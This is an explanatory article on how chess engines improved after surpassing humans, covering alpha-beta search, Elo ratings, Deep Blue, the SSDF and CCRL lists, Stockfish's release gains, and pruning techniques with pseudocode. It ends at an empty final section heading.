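# How chess engines kept improving after they surpassed humans

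## How a chess engine works and how its strength is measured

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. Engines overtook the best human players around the turn of the century. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a six-game match, and in 2006 Rybka, a program for ordinary PCs, reached a higher rating than any human had held. In 2026 new versions of Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers develop, still clearly beat their predecessors. Better software and faster computers both contributed to the improvement. Hobbyists have measured engines on a common scale since 1984, so chess offers an unusually long record of a machine skill that kept improving after it passed the human level.

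### Search and evaluation

Shannon (1950) pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that, because chess involves no chance or hidden information, every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw. In principle, a machine could find out which by following every line of moves to the end of the game and working backwards. These branching lines form the game tree. Each position that a search visits is a node, and a move by one side is a ply.

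The tree of possible moves is too large to search completely. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives 10^120 possible lines of play. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

An engine looks only some plies ahead, then scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, which judges a position without looking any further. Shannon's example counts material at the values beginners learn (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), subtracts half a point for each doubled, isolated or backward pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and subtracts Black's total from White's. A score of +1 means that White is better off by about a pawn. Shannon called the half and the tenth rough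 estimates, and much of the later work on engines went into improving such estimates. He also saw that such a formula works only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, it gives one side a nine-point lead that disappears with the recapture. Engines therefore follow captures to their end before scoring a position.

Minimax is the rule for carrying the scores back to the position on the board. White picks the move that leads to the highest score, assuming Black will answer with the reply that leads to the lowest. Shannon drew a tree with three moves for White and three replies to each, in which Black's best replies led to scores of +1, −7 and −6. The table below uses those three scores; the other six are made up.

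| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, 0 | −7 |
| C | +3, −6, +5 | −6 |

White should play A, which guarantees +1. Move B might bring +2, but only if Black blunders.

Alpha-beta search finds the same move without scoring all nine positions. Suppose it works through the table row by row, from left to right. After the three replies to A, White is sure of +1. The first reply to B leads to −7, so Black can hold White to −7 or worse. B is therefore inferior to A whatever the other two replies lead to, and the search skips them, which is called a cut-off. The first reply to C gives +3, so C could still be better than A. The second gives −6, which rules C out, and the search skips the third. In total, it scores six positions.

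How much alpha-beta saves depends on the order in which it searches the moves. If it takes B first, then C, then A, it finds no cut-off and has to score all nine positions. If it starts with A and tries Black's best reply first each time, it needs to score only five. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) puts the size of the alpha-beta tree between the order of w^(d/2) and the order of w^d, where w is the number of moves in every position and d is the depth in plies. With the paper's figure of 35 moves per position for chess, a full search eight plies deep ends in about 2.25 trillion positions, of which alpha-beta with perfect ordering has to score about 3 million. Good ordering lets an engine look about twice as far ahead as a full search for the same work, though each extra ply still multiplies the work by about six on average.

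Real engines come fairly close to perfect move ordering. Plaat and colleagues tested Phoenix, a tournament chess program, along with a checkers program and an Othello program. At the nodes where Phoenix found a cut-off, the first move it tried was enough roughly nine times in ten or more. But they also argued that the usual theoretical minimum overstated the number of nodes a search needs, because alpha-beta stops at the first refutation even where a different one would have taken far fewer nodes to prove. So in 1994, decades after programmers had adopted alpha-beta, there was still room for better search on the same machine.

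Two kinds of stored knowledge help the search. Different move orders often lead to the same position, so an engine keeps the results of positions it has already searched in a hash table and looks there before searching again. Plaat and colleagues found that in chess, at a depth of nine plies, this shrinks the smallest possible tree to a quarter of its size. An endgame tablebase holds the exact result, under best play, of every position with up to a certain number of pieces. Tablebases are practical for a handful of pieces, and the test computer described in *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) had them for up to six. Shannon had dismissed the idea of a similar dictionary for all of chess, which he thought would need about 10^43 entries.

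An engine's speed is usually measured in nodes, or positions, per second. According to IBM's company history page *Deep Blue*, an MIT program of 1962 could evaluate 1,100 positions per second and Deep Blue 200 million. A faster engine is not necessarily stronger, because an engine with a more careful evaluation function visits fewer nodes per second but may well play better.

### The Elo scale

Chess players measure strength with a system that Arpad Elo devised for human tournaments. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

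E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Rating difference D | 10^(−D/400) | Expected score | Points from 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.750 | 0.571 | 57 |
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.760 | 76 |
| 700 | 0.018 | 0.983 | 98 |

A player rated 50 points above an opponent is expected to score about 57 points in 100 games, an advantage that is hard to notice over a few games. If the gap is 700 points, the weaker player is expected to score about two points in 100 games. The formula predicts only the average score, not the mix of wins, draws and losses. A score of 57 could come from 57 wins and 43 losses, or from 14 wins and 86 draws. The second is more realistic between strong engines, which draw often.

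Testers use the formula in reverse, working out the rating difference that would have predicted the score in the games they played. The best-known early tester of engines is the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which has published a rating list since the 1980s. The list gives engine ratings computed from many games played under fixed conditions. In the July 2020 list, Rybka 1.2 scored 70 per cent over 933 games against opponents with an average rating of 2761 (SSDF, 2020). That score corresponds to a lead of 147 points, which added to 2761 gives the listed rating of 2908. Even after that many games, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 25 points either way.

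Testers learn much less from lopsided matches than from close ones. When two engines are nearly equal, one extra point in a hundred games changes the estimated rating difference by about 7 Elo, but going from 98 to 99 points changes it by more than 120. In a mid-1990s Q&A, SSDF called matches between opponents more than 400 points apart meaningless for this reason. It also warned readers not to attach significance to differences of 10 or 20 points in its list.

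The formula also uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding a thousand points to every player's rating would leave every prediction the same, so ratings are meaningful only among players connected by games, directly or through other opponents. The international chess federation, FIDE, computes grandmasters' ratings from games between humans, while engines play other engines. SSDF explained that games between computers alone yield ratings that are valid only among those computers. To tie its list to the human scale, the association entered computers in serious tournaments, where they played several hundred games against Swedish players, and used the results to set the level of the list. This tied the list only to the Swedish scale; SSDF estimated that American ratings were about 150 points higher for players of the same strength.

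SSDF repeatedly had to adjust its ratings to keep them in line with human ones. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, it lowered the whole list six times between 1985 and 1989, by some 180 points in total, and by another 100 points in 2000 because the top engines were rated too high compared with humans. In *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, a post on a computer chess forum, Tomic (2000) argued that engine-only games exaggerate rating differences. Programs share the same main strengths, such as short-range tactics, so a small advantage in them decides more games between engines than it would against people. If so, the list rated the best programs too high and the weakest too low, and a uniform cut could not correct both errors. The argument is plausible, but testing it would require many games between humans and engines, which SSDF was already finding hard to arrange.

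People compare human and engine ratings anyway. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) subtract the highest human rating on record, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in May 2014, from the 3547 of a 2021 version of Stockfish. They treat the 665-point difference as a forecast of how a match would go. Stockfish would surely win, but the difference could be far too high or too low because the two ratings come from pools with hardly any games between them.

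### Deep Blue

Deep Blue grew out of ChipTest, a chess machine that Feng-hsiung Hsu helped to develop as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985. IBM hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell four years later. Deep Blue, the machine they built there, was a supercomputer with chess circuits added. It had 32 general processors according to IBM, or 30 according to Thompson and colleagues, with 480 specialised chess processors attached. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, states that each chess chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. At that rate, 480 chips could have searched about a billion positions per second, five times the 200 million that IBM reports for the whole machine. Presumably many chips were idle at any moment, since a single alpha-beta search is hard to divide among hundreds of processors. Even at 200 million positions per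 second, Deep Blue could search 36 billion positions in three minutes, the average time for a move in tournament play. It needed that speed in part because its search lacked some of the shortcuts that later engines use.

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first win by a computer against a reigning champion at regular time controls, but lost the match 4–2. Over the following year, IBM's team improved its evaluation function and endgame databases and brought in more grandmasters as advisers. In the rematch in New York in May 1997, Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were drawn. Deep Blue then won the sixth game and the match, 3.5–2.5. The Computer History Museum describes it as the first computer system to defeat a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament time controls.

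### When engines passed humans

Six games are very little evidence of relative strength, though many accounts treat that match as the point when engines surpassed humans. *Historic trends in chess AI*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of technological progress, dates superhuman chess programs to 1997. Deep Blue's score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo, but if Kasparov had won the last game instead of losing it, the same calculation would have put him 58 points ahead. Over the two matches together, he outscored the machine 6.5 to 5.5, although he faced a weaker version in the first. IBM retired Deep Blue after the second match, so nobody could collect more games.

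The same group, AI Impacts, gave a different date, 2006, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). It reasoned that a match win does not show that Deep Blue would have had the higher rating, so it looked for the year when the top rating on SSDF's list passed the top human rating. Rybka 1.2 was then rated 2902, above Kasparov's peak of 2851 and the 2882 that Carlsen would reach eight years later.

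The 2006 date is more striking because Rybka ran without a chess chip. In 1999, Hsu had suggested that a redesigned chess chip, searching 30 million positions per second, might let a desktop PC beat the world champion. SSDF's testers ran Rybka 1.2 on a PC with a 1.2 GHz Athlon processor.

The 2006 date rests on far more games than the 1997 match, but its link to human players is weaker. Rybka earned its rating against other engines, and the last adjustment to human results that the Chessprogramming Wiki lists was made in 2000, many engine versions earlier. That adjustment lowered the ratings on SSDF's list by 100 points, about twice Rybka's lead over Kasparov. Rybka was only about as strong as Kasparov if the list was still 50 points too high in 2006, and some engine had already passed him if the 2000 cut was too large. The evidence supports a crossing somewhere between 1997 and 2006, but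 not a more exact date. This uncertainty matters less for later years, because engines' ratings kept rising. By July 2020 the best engine on the list was rated 3558, on much faster hardware, and its 650-point lead over Rybka 1.2 was more than twice the sum of all the corrections SSDF had ever made to the list's level.

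## How much stronger engines have become since they passed the best humans

The best engine on SSDF's list was rated 2418 at the end of 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, and 3586 at the end of 2023, when SSDF stopped publishing. Taken literally, the 1,168-point rise means the 1997 leader would score about one point in 800 games against the 2023 leader. Ratings climbed fairly steadily until 2020. The pace since then is harder to establish because the newer figures come from other lists and from matches between versions of a single engine.

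### The SSDF ratings

SSDF's testers moved to faster computers every few years. The table groups the top ratings by the processor on which the leading engine ran.

| Processor | Top rating at the end of each year | Rise on that processor |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium, 200 MHz | 1997: 2418, 1998: 2460 | 42 |
| K6-2, 450 MHz | 1999: 2594, 2000: 2607 | 13 |
| Athlon, 1.2 GHz | 2001: 2709, 2002: 2759, 2003: 2791, 2004: 2800, 2005: 2808, 2006: 2902, 2007: 2935 | 226 |
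| Q6600, 2.4 GHz, four cores | 2008: 3238, 2009: 3232, 2010: 3227, 2011: 3216, 2012: 3221, 2013: 3241, 2014: 3295, 2015: 3334, 2016: 3366 | 128 |
| Ryzen 1800X, 3.6 GHz, eight cores | 2017: 3406, 2018: 3502, 2019: 3529, 2020: 3573, 2021: 3578 | 172 |
| Graphics card (RTX 3060 Ti) | 2022: 3581, 2023: 3586 | 5 |

The top rating rose by 582 points, about half of the total gain, in the five years when the leader ran on a new machine. A new program also took the lead in each of those years, so the 582 points can't be attributed to hardware alone. The total may be about 100 points too low if the ratings for 1997 to 1999 date from before SSDF's 100-point cut in 2000.

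The largest rise by far was 303 points, between 2007 and 2008. AI Impacts fitted a straight line to the earlier ratings and found that the 2008 rating came about four years ahead of that trend. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 report by Katja Grace that AI Impacts quotes, attributed the jump to SSDF introducing the faster Q6600 machine and the new engine Deep Rybka 3 at the same time. The average program on the list gained about 120 points, presumably from the faster machine. Two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also recorded a big jump when Rybka 3 appeared, but it was roughly 120 points smaller than SSDF's. That leaves about 180 points for the program, still more than the top rating rose in any other year after 1997.

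The top rating then stayed about the same for four years. *SSDF Rating List 2010-09-09* (Karlsson, 2010) gives Deep Rybka 3 a rating of 3213 from 1,085 games, 45 points ahead of the second engine, Naum 4.2. The same program had been rated 3238 on the same machine two years earlier, but the margin of error was about 25 points, so the decline is too small to be meaningful.

Averaged over longer periods, the top rating rose steadily, with no sharp change of pace around the time engines passed the world champion. It grew by about 61 points a year from 1984 to 1997, when engines were still weaker than the champion, then by 54 a year from 1997 to 2006, 48 from 2006 to 2013 and 47 from 2013 to 2020.

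After 2020 the top rating almost stopped rising, probably in part because testing was slow. According to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12*, each side had two hours for its first 40 moves and another hour for every 20 after that. The list grew from 150,612 games in July 2019 to 162,991 in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), or about 3,200 games a year. Stockfish 13 led the list at the end of 2021, although Stockfish 14 had already been released. The same version of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that uses a large neural network, led in both 2022 and 2023.

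### The CCRL ratings

The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), run by another group of volunteers, cover the later years better. According to *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), testers give every engine the equivalent of 15 minutes for 40 moves, or two minutes plus one second per move in blitz, on an Intel i7-4770K, a desktop processor from 2013. Testers with faster computers give the engines less time, so most of the rise on these lists comes from software.

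*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on the slower list as of 19 April 2026. That 208-point gap looks too large, because Leela was only 13 points behind Stockfish 18, with a margin of error of 21, on CCRL's September list for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns are shuffled at the start. Leela's rating depends heavily on the graphics card and the version used, since the card has no obvious equivalent on the reference processor.

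The absolute level of these ratings is arbitrary. Banks lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 for Fischer random chess and 3829 for a similar variant. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3692, and *VLTC Stockfish testing* (Pohl, 2026), a running series of long matches between Stockfish versions, puts it at 3875. Pohl calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engine ratings stopped having a realistic human equivalent once engines became superhuman. The Stockfish team once expressed the gap between engines and humans in thinking time instead, estimating that Stockfish 11 on a four-core processor would play level with the human champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's time.

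Other engines are similar in strength to Stockfish. On the Fischer random list, an engine called Reckless was eight points ahead of Stockfish, a lead within the margin of error. On the other variant's list, the top eleven engines were within 63 points of one another.

### The gains Stockfish states

Stockfish's developers compare each new release with an earlier version when they announce it. The table covers releases 12 to 19, except the minor release 14.1. A game pair is two games from the same opening with colours reversed, and the engine that scores more points across both wins the pair.

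| Release | Year | Compared with | Stated Elo gain | Game pairs won for each one lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 12 | 2020 | 11 | none | at least 10 |
| Stockfish 13 | 2021 | 12 | at least 35 | none stated |
| Stockfish 14 | 2021 | 13 | none | 4 |
| Stockfish 15 | 2022 | 14 | 36 | 9 |
| Stockfish 15.1 | 2022 | 15 | none for ordinary chess | 2 |
| Stockfish 16 | 2023 | 15 | up to 50 | up to 12 |
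| Stockfish 16.1 | 2024 | 16 | up to 27 | over 2 |
| Stockfish 17 | 2024 | 16 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | 2025 | 17 | up to 20 | close to 2 |
| Stockfish 18 | 2026 | 17 | up to 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 | 2026 | 18 | up to 44 | more than 3 |

Stockfish 12, the first release to evaluate positions with a neural network, made the largest gain. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reported an estimate of about 130 points. Larry Kaufman, co-author of the rival engine Komodo, reported in *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020) that version 12 scored 180 wins, 19 losses and 301 draws against version 11 in a match he ran himself, a lead of 116 Elo. He put its lead over the best development version without a network, from the end of July, at less than 100 Elo, so part of the gain came from other work since Stockfish 11.

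Some of the Elo gains in the column overlap, so adding them all up would count some points twice. The 46 points for Stockfish 17 are a gain over 16, so they already include the 27 points for 16.1. The 46 points for Stockfish 18 likewise include the 20 for 17.1. Without the double counting, the stated gains from 15 to 19 come to 186 points. Even this total doesn't predict how far Stockfish's rating should have risen, for two reasons.

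### Self-play matches and unbalanced openings

A match between two versions of the same engine exaggerates the difference in strength. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a blog post from 2021, compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13. The gap was 631 Elo in the Stockfish team's tests but 379 on the CCRL list, where both versions had played many other engines. The old version would be expected to score about three points in 100 games with the larger gap and ten with the smaller.

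This is probably because two versions of Stockfish share most of their code and so evaluate most positions the same way. The improvements are the main difference between them and therefore decide most of the games that one side wins. Against a different engine, that engine's own strengths and weaknesses decide some games regardless of what has changed in Stockfish. The developers also keep changes that do well against the existing version, so they select for gains against Stockfish in particular. The CCRL figure is the better guide to how much stronger engines have become in general.

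The choice of openings also affects the result. Top engines draw most of their games from the normal starting position. An engine that wins two games in 100 and draws the rest is only 7 Elo ahead, and testers need thousands of games to distinguish that lead from luck. Testers therefore start from positions in which White already has a large advantage, and each engine plays White once. Two equal engines will usually split the pair of games, because White wins both or both are drawn. A stronger engine can win with White and draw with Black.

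Pohl uses openings of this kind, which the Stockfish project also used for a time. In his 39,000 games, White won 36.5 per cent and Black won 0.1 per cent (41 games). In the blitz list of CCRL (2026), which uses general openings, Black won 22.4 per cent of nearly two million games, though many of those were between engines of very different strength.

Stockfish 18's gain of 46 Elo points corresponds to a score of about 56.6 per cent. It won four game pairs for each one it lost. If the winner of a pair usually scores one win and one draw, that means roughly 35 pairs won, 9 lost and 56 tied out of 100. With balanced openings, many of the wins in those 35 pairs would become draws, and the same two versions would be fewer Elo points apart.

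The ratio of game pairs won to lost isn't a stable measure either. Stockfish 15 gained 36 Elo and won nine pairs for each one it lost, while Stockfish 19 gained 44 Elo but won little more than three. The ratio dropped around the time of Stockfish 16.1, when the team announced a new collection of test openings ten times larger than the previous one. The new openings are a plausible cause.

Independent tests give smaller gains. In Pohl's matches, each side has 30 minutes plus five seconds a move, and each version plays 3,000 games against Stockfish 19. Stockfish 17 comes out 35 points above Stockfish 16, Stockfish 18 comes out 29 above 17, and Stockfish 19 comes out 30 above 18. These gains total 94 points, compared with 136 in the announcements. The announcements use the phrase "up to", which probably explains the difference if the team quotes the best result from several test conditions.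 Pohl's longer thinking time may also narrow the gaps between versions. Self-play and unbalanced openings don't explain the difference, because both sets of tests use them.

The contrast with SSDF is even greater. The Stockfish team rated version 11 at 50 points above version 10, and in Kaufman's match, version 12 came out another 116 points above version 11, for a total gain of 166. On SSDF's list, which is based on long games against a mixture of opponents, Stockfish 12 was only 44 points above Stockfish 10 on the same processor. Each SSDF rating has a margin of error of around 30 points, which is too small to explain the difference.

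### Whether the pace has changed

Releases appear at irregular intervals, so the gain per release is a poor measure of how fast engines improve. Stockfish 17 gained 46 Elo points over version 16 in more than 14 months, while Stockfish 19 gained 44 over version 18 in about seven months. The next table converts the gains to Elo per year. Only rows from the same source are comparable.

| Source | Period | Elo per year |
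|---|---|---|
| SSDF, top engine | 1997–2020 | 50 |
| CCRL, Stockfish 3 to 13 | 2013–2021 | 47 |
| CCRL, Stockfish 13 to the version rated in April 2026 | 2021–2026 | about 21 |
| Stockfish's statements, 7 to 14 | 2016–2021 | about 80 |
| Stockfish's statements, 15 to 18 | 2022 to January 2026 | about 37 |
| Stockfish's statements, 18 to 19 | January to September 2026 | about 74 |
| Pohl, 16 to 18 | June 2023 to January 2026 | about 25 |
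| Pohl, 18 to 19 | January to September 2026 | about 50 |

The annual gain seems to have fallen by about half after 2021 and then recovered in 2026, but both changes need careful interpretation. The CCRL figure for 2021 to 2026 assumes that Stockfish 13's rating of 3544, given in the 2021 blog post, comes from the same list as the April 2026 rating of 3652. It also assumes that the list's level stayed constant, and a forum thread, *The latest CCRL update (1st August 2025)* (2025), discusses how the ratings of unchanged engines still move between updates. The 80 points a year that the Stockfish team claimed for 2016 to 2021 include the unusual step to a neural network. Without Kaufman's 116 points for version 12, the pace would have been a little under 60 points a year, still well above 37.

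Stockfish appears to have improved faster in 2026, and the evidence is stronger than the short period suggests. Pohl's rating for Stockfish 18 has a margin of error of nine points, so its successor gained at least 21 points in seven months. That is about 35 points a year, compared with 25 a year over the preceding period. By 22 November, a development version was another 15 points ahead, with a margin of error of nine. Still, seven months is too short to tell whether the faster pace will last or came from one good batch of ideas.

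The slowdown after 2021 is harder to interpret. Developers may have found fewer improvements, or the improvements may have been as large as before but earned fewer points because the best engines draw so often. Unbalanced openings lead to fewer draws, but Stockfish changed its openings during this period, and no series covers all of it under constant conditions. SSDF stopped in 2023, and Pohl's current series goes back only to Stockfish 16. Testing the older releases under his conditions would show whether Stockfish improved faster before 2021, at least against other versions of itself.

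## Search refinements since Deep Blue

Modern engines look further ahead than Deep Blue did while visiting far fewer nodes, because they spend little or no time on moves that seem irrelevant. Plain alpha-beta always reaches the same result as a full search. The newer methods don't guarantee this and sometimes miss a good move, but the time they save lets the engine search the remaining moves more deeply, and on balance it plays much better.

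### What Deep Blue searched

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who designed Deep Blue, wanted it to search every sequence of moves to a reasonable minimum depth, to guard against simple errors. This full-width depth averaged 12.2 plies in a three-minute search. Deep Blue then searched some lines further, which programmers call extending them. The designers credited the victory over Kasparov partly to their emphasis on extensions.

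Deep Blue's designers left out pruning, which means skipping moves that alpha-beta would have searched. Their early research on null-move pruning didn't convince them to use it in the chess chips.

If Deep Blue searched 36 billion positions in three minutes, each of its 12.2 plies multiplied the work by about seven. With 35 legal moves per position and perfect move ordering, alpha-beta search would multiply the work by only 5.9 per ply, the square root of 35. Extensions and imperfect ordering probably explain the difference.

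### Null-move pruning

An alpha-beta search carries two limits from node to node. Alpha is the score that the side to move can already secure by choosing differently earlier in the line. Beta is the highest score that the opponent will allow that side, because the opponent also has earlier alternatives. Once a move scores beta or more, the search can leave the node because the opponent will avoid the position.

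Null-move pruning looks for a beta cut-off without trying a real move. The engine lets the side to move pass, then searches the opponent's replies to a smaller depth than usual. If the score is still at least beta, the engine assumes that some real move would do at least as well and stops searching that node. This usually works because having the move is nearly always an advantage in chess. For example, if White is a rook ahead and would still be a rook ahead after Black moved twice in a row, the engine hardly needs a careful search to establish that White's position is good.

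With ten plies remaining, the engine would search the position after a real move to nine plies. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2008) gives two plies as a typical reduction, so the search after a pass covers only seven. At a factor of 5.9 per ply, that takes about one thirty-fifth as much work. The paper also recommends testing only whether the score reaches beta, which takes less work than finding the exact score. Stockfish's code from early 2025 reduces the depth far more and would search two plies or fewer after the pass.

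Null-move search fails in zugzwang, where a player would be fine if allowed to pass but every legal move makes things worse. For example, suppose White has a king on e6 and a pawn on d6, and Black has only a king on e8. If Black has to move, the king must give way and the pawn promotes. If Black could pass, White could not win, because after the pawn advances to d7 with check, Black's king goes to d8, and White must either abandon the pawn or give stalemate. A null-move search for Black therefore scores this lost position as a draw.

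Zugzwang is common in endings with only kings and pawns and rare elsewhere. In the forum thread *Null move*, Pope lists the conditions Stockfish applied in 2020 before trying a pass. The side to move must have a piece other than pawns and the king, the evaluation must already be at least beta, and the previous move must not have been a pass. An engine can also confirm the result with a verification search, which searches real moves to the same reduced depth, with passing forbidden. In its early 2025 code, Stockfish did this only when at least 16 plies remained. In the forum thread *What is verification search & what is it for*, one contributor says verification helps with chess problems but adds little playing strength because zugzwang is relatively rare.

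### Late move reductions

Null-move pruning helps at nodes where one good move is enough for a cut-off. At many other nodes no move is good enough, and plain alpha-beta has to refute every move. Late move reductions save most of that work. The engine sorts the moves, then searches the first few to full depth and the rest to a smaller depth. If a reduced search gives a score above alpha, the move may be better than expected, so the engine searches it again to full depth.

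The saving can be large. For example, at a node with 35 moves, none of which beats alpha, the engine searches three moves fully and the other 32 with a reduction of two plies. Each reduced search takes about 1/35 of the work of a full one, so all 32 together take less work than one full search, and the node takes about 11 per cent of the original work. The same saving recurs at nodes further down the tree.

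Reductions work because good move ordering usually puts the best move near the front, as it did in Phoenix. A reduction does little harm when it makes a bad move look good, since the second search corrects the mistake. It does harm when a strong move looks bad at the smaller depth, such as a quiet king move whose purpose becomes visible only six plies later, because the engine discards the move without searching it again.

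When a reduced search causes an engine to miss a good move, the error is often temporary. Engines use iterative deepening: they search to a depth of one ply, then start again with two, then three, and so on until time runs out. An engine may reject a move at nominal depth 20 but choose it at 23, when even the reduced search is deep enough to show why the move is good.

Programmers limit the danger by exempting certain moves. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, most engines don't reduce captures, promotions, checks, replies to check, or moves close to the end of the search. Stockfish, however, reduces some captures. The wiki's article *Late Move Reductions* adds that Stockfish varies the depth of the second search. In the early 2025 code, a move that does very well in the reduced search gets an extra ply in the second, and one that barely succeeds gets one ply less.

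The following pseudocode combines the two techniques in one search node. Every score is from the viewpoint of the side to move, so it changes sign when the turn passes. The number 1 is the smallest possible difference between two scores.

```
search(position, alpha, beta, depth, may_pass):
    if depth <= 0:
        return search_captures(position, alpha, beta)
    if no_legal_moves(position):
        return mate_or_stalemate_score(position)

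    # Null-move pruning: is the position good enough after a pass?
    if may_pass and not in_check(position)
            and has_piece_besides_king_and_pawns(position)
            and evaluate(position) >= beta:
        score = -search(pass_turn(position),
                        -beta, -beta + 1, depth - 3, false)
        if score >= beta:
            return beta

    best = -infinity
    count = 0
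    for move in ordered_moves(position):
        count = count + 1
        next = play(position, move)

        # Late move reductions: try later quiet moves less deeply
        if count > 3 and depth >= 3 and not in_check(position)
                and not capture_promotion_or_check(move):
            score = -search(next, -alpha - 1, -alpha, depth - 3, true)
            if score > alpha:
                score = -search(next, -beta, -alpha, depth - 1, true)
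        else:
            score = -search(next, -beta, -alpha, depth - 1, true)

        best = max(best, score)
        alpha = max(alpha, score)
        if alpha >= beta:
            break                     # cut-off
    return best
```

A normal move uses one ply, so `depth - 1` is a full-depth search and `depth - 3` reduces the search by two plies. After a pass, `may_pass` is false, so the two sides can't pass one after the other. A real engine would also check its hash table first and vary both reductions from node to node.

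### Futility pruning

Near the end of a line, futility pruning often lets an engine skip quiet moves without searching them. The engine adds a safety margin to the position's evaluation and skips these moves if the total is still below alpha, the score it has already secured elsewhere. For example, if White has secured +1, the current position evaluates at −3, and two plies remain, a margin of two pawns brings the total only to −1. The engine skips White's quiet moves because they rarely improve the evaluation by four pawns that quickly. The margin grows with the remaining depth because more can change in more plies.

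A second form applies the same reasoning to good positions. If the evaluation minus a margin is still at least beta, the engine leaves the node immediately. Programmers also call this static null-move pruning, because it leads to the same conclusion as a null move but uses a margin instead of a search.

Stockfish has come to use the second form at much greater depths. In 2013 it did so only with fewer than four plies remaining, according to *Dev Builds » 20131107-1846* (2013) from Next Chess Move, a site that tests development versions of Stockfish and reproduces the programmers' notes. The limit was eight plies in the code from around Stockfish 15, and 14 plies in the code from early 2025.

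Futility pruning fails when the evaluation misses something large, especially a forced mate. A side down a queen may have a quiet move that makes mate unavoidable, but an engine that only adds a margin to the material count will skip it. Stockfish's developers were still working on this problem in August 2026, when a patch listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026) made the depth limit variable to improve mate finding.

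### Singular extensions

Singular extensions search a move more deeply when it is the only good one in a position. If all the other moves lose, the assessment of the whole line depends on that move, so a mistake about it is serious. Thomas Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu published the idea in 1988, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Murray Campbell*, years before Campbell and Hsu's machine beat Kasparov.

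Stockfish uses a quick test to find singular moves, which are clearly better than every alternative. It takes the best move stored in the hash table and its score from an earlier search, then searches all the other moves to about half the normal depth. If none comes within a small margin of that score, the engine treats the stored move as singular and searches it at least one ply deeper. In the early 2025 code, the extension could reach three plies if the alternatives were far worse.

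The same test can shorten the search. If another move reaches beta when the stored move is excluded, the position probably has at least two moves good enough for a cut-off, so the engine stops searching that position. Programmers call this multi-cut pruning.

Extensions may waste time, though they don't make the engine miss moves as pruning can. In a long series of forced replies, each extension can lead to another until the search gets stuck. Stockfish therefore stops extending a line once it is twice as long as the nominal depth.

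### Move ordering and history tables

Late move reductions make move ordering more important than it was for Deep Blue. Poor ordering makes a plain alpha-beta search slower but doesn't change its result. With reductions, a good move near the end of the list may never be searched to full depth.

Engines usually try the best move from the hash table first, then promising captures. Quiet moves are harder to sort because they don't immediately change the material on the board. Engines sort them with a history table, which records how well each move has done in the current search. The simplest table has an entry for each combination of side, starting square and destination square. When a quiet move causes a cut-off, the engine raises its entry and lowers the entries of the quiet moves it had already tried without success. At other nodes, it tries moves with high entries earlier. Jonathan Schaeffer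 described this history heuristic in 1983.

The method works because the positions in one search have much in common. If moving a rook to an open file refutes one of Black's plans, it probably refutes similar plans in neighbouring lines. The method fails when a small difference on the board turns a usually good move into a blunder, or a usually bad move into a good one.

Later engines made the record more specific with continuation history, which stores how well a move has done after a particular earlier move. For example, a pawn push that attacks a bishop may score high just after the bishop has arrived and low otherwise. Around version 15, Stockfish combined tables for the moves one, two, four and six plies earlier, and by early 2025 it covered each of the previous six plies. It also used history to decide how much to reduce the search depth for each move, searching moves with good records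 more deeply. The developers estimated that this adjustment alone was worth about 30 Elo in the version 15 code.

### Correction history

Besides history tables, which record which moves worked, engines use correction history to record where the evaluation function was wrong. When the engine finishes searching a node, it stores the difference between its initial evaluation and the score the search returned. It files this difference under some feature of the position, such as the arrangement of the pawns or the last move. When it later meets a position with the same feature, it adjusts the new evaluation by the average difference stored.

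Correction history helps engines evaluate fortresses, for example. Suppose White is two pawns ahead but can't break through because the pawns are locked. The evaluation function gives +2, but searches keep returning scores near +0.3. After enough of these searches, the engine lowers its evaluation of other positions with the same pawn structure, without having to rediscover the blockade each time. Stockfish's team highlighted correction history in version 18 and credited it, along with other refinements, with much better stalemate detection and fortress evaluation.

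The correction can be wrong when two positions share a feature but differ in something more important, such as whether a bishop can get around the locked pawns. The tables also contain information only from lines the engine has already searched.

A large correction also indicates that the evaluation function is unreliable in positions of this kind. Pruning relies on the evaluation, so Stockfish prunes more cautiously in these positions. A January 2025 patch in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346* (2025) requires a wider margin for futility pruning when the correction is large. Other Stockfish code from early 2025 also reduced the search depth of later moves by less in such cases.

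### How much each technique is worth

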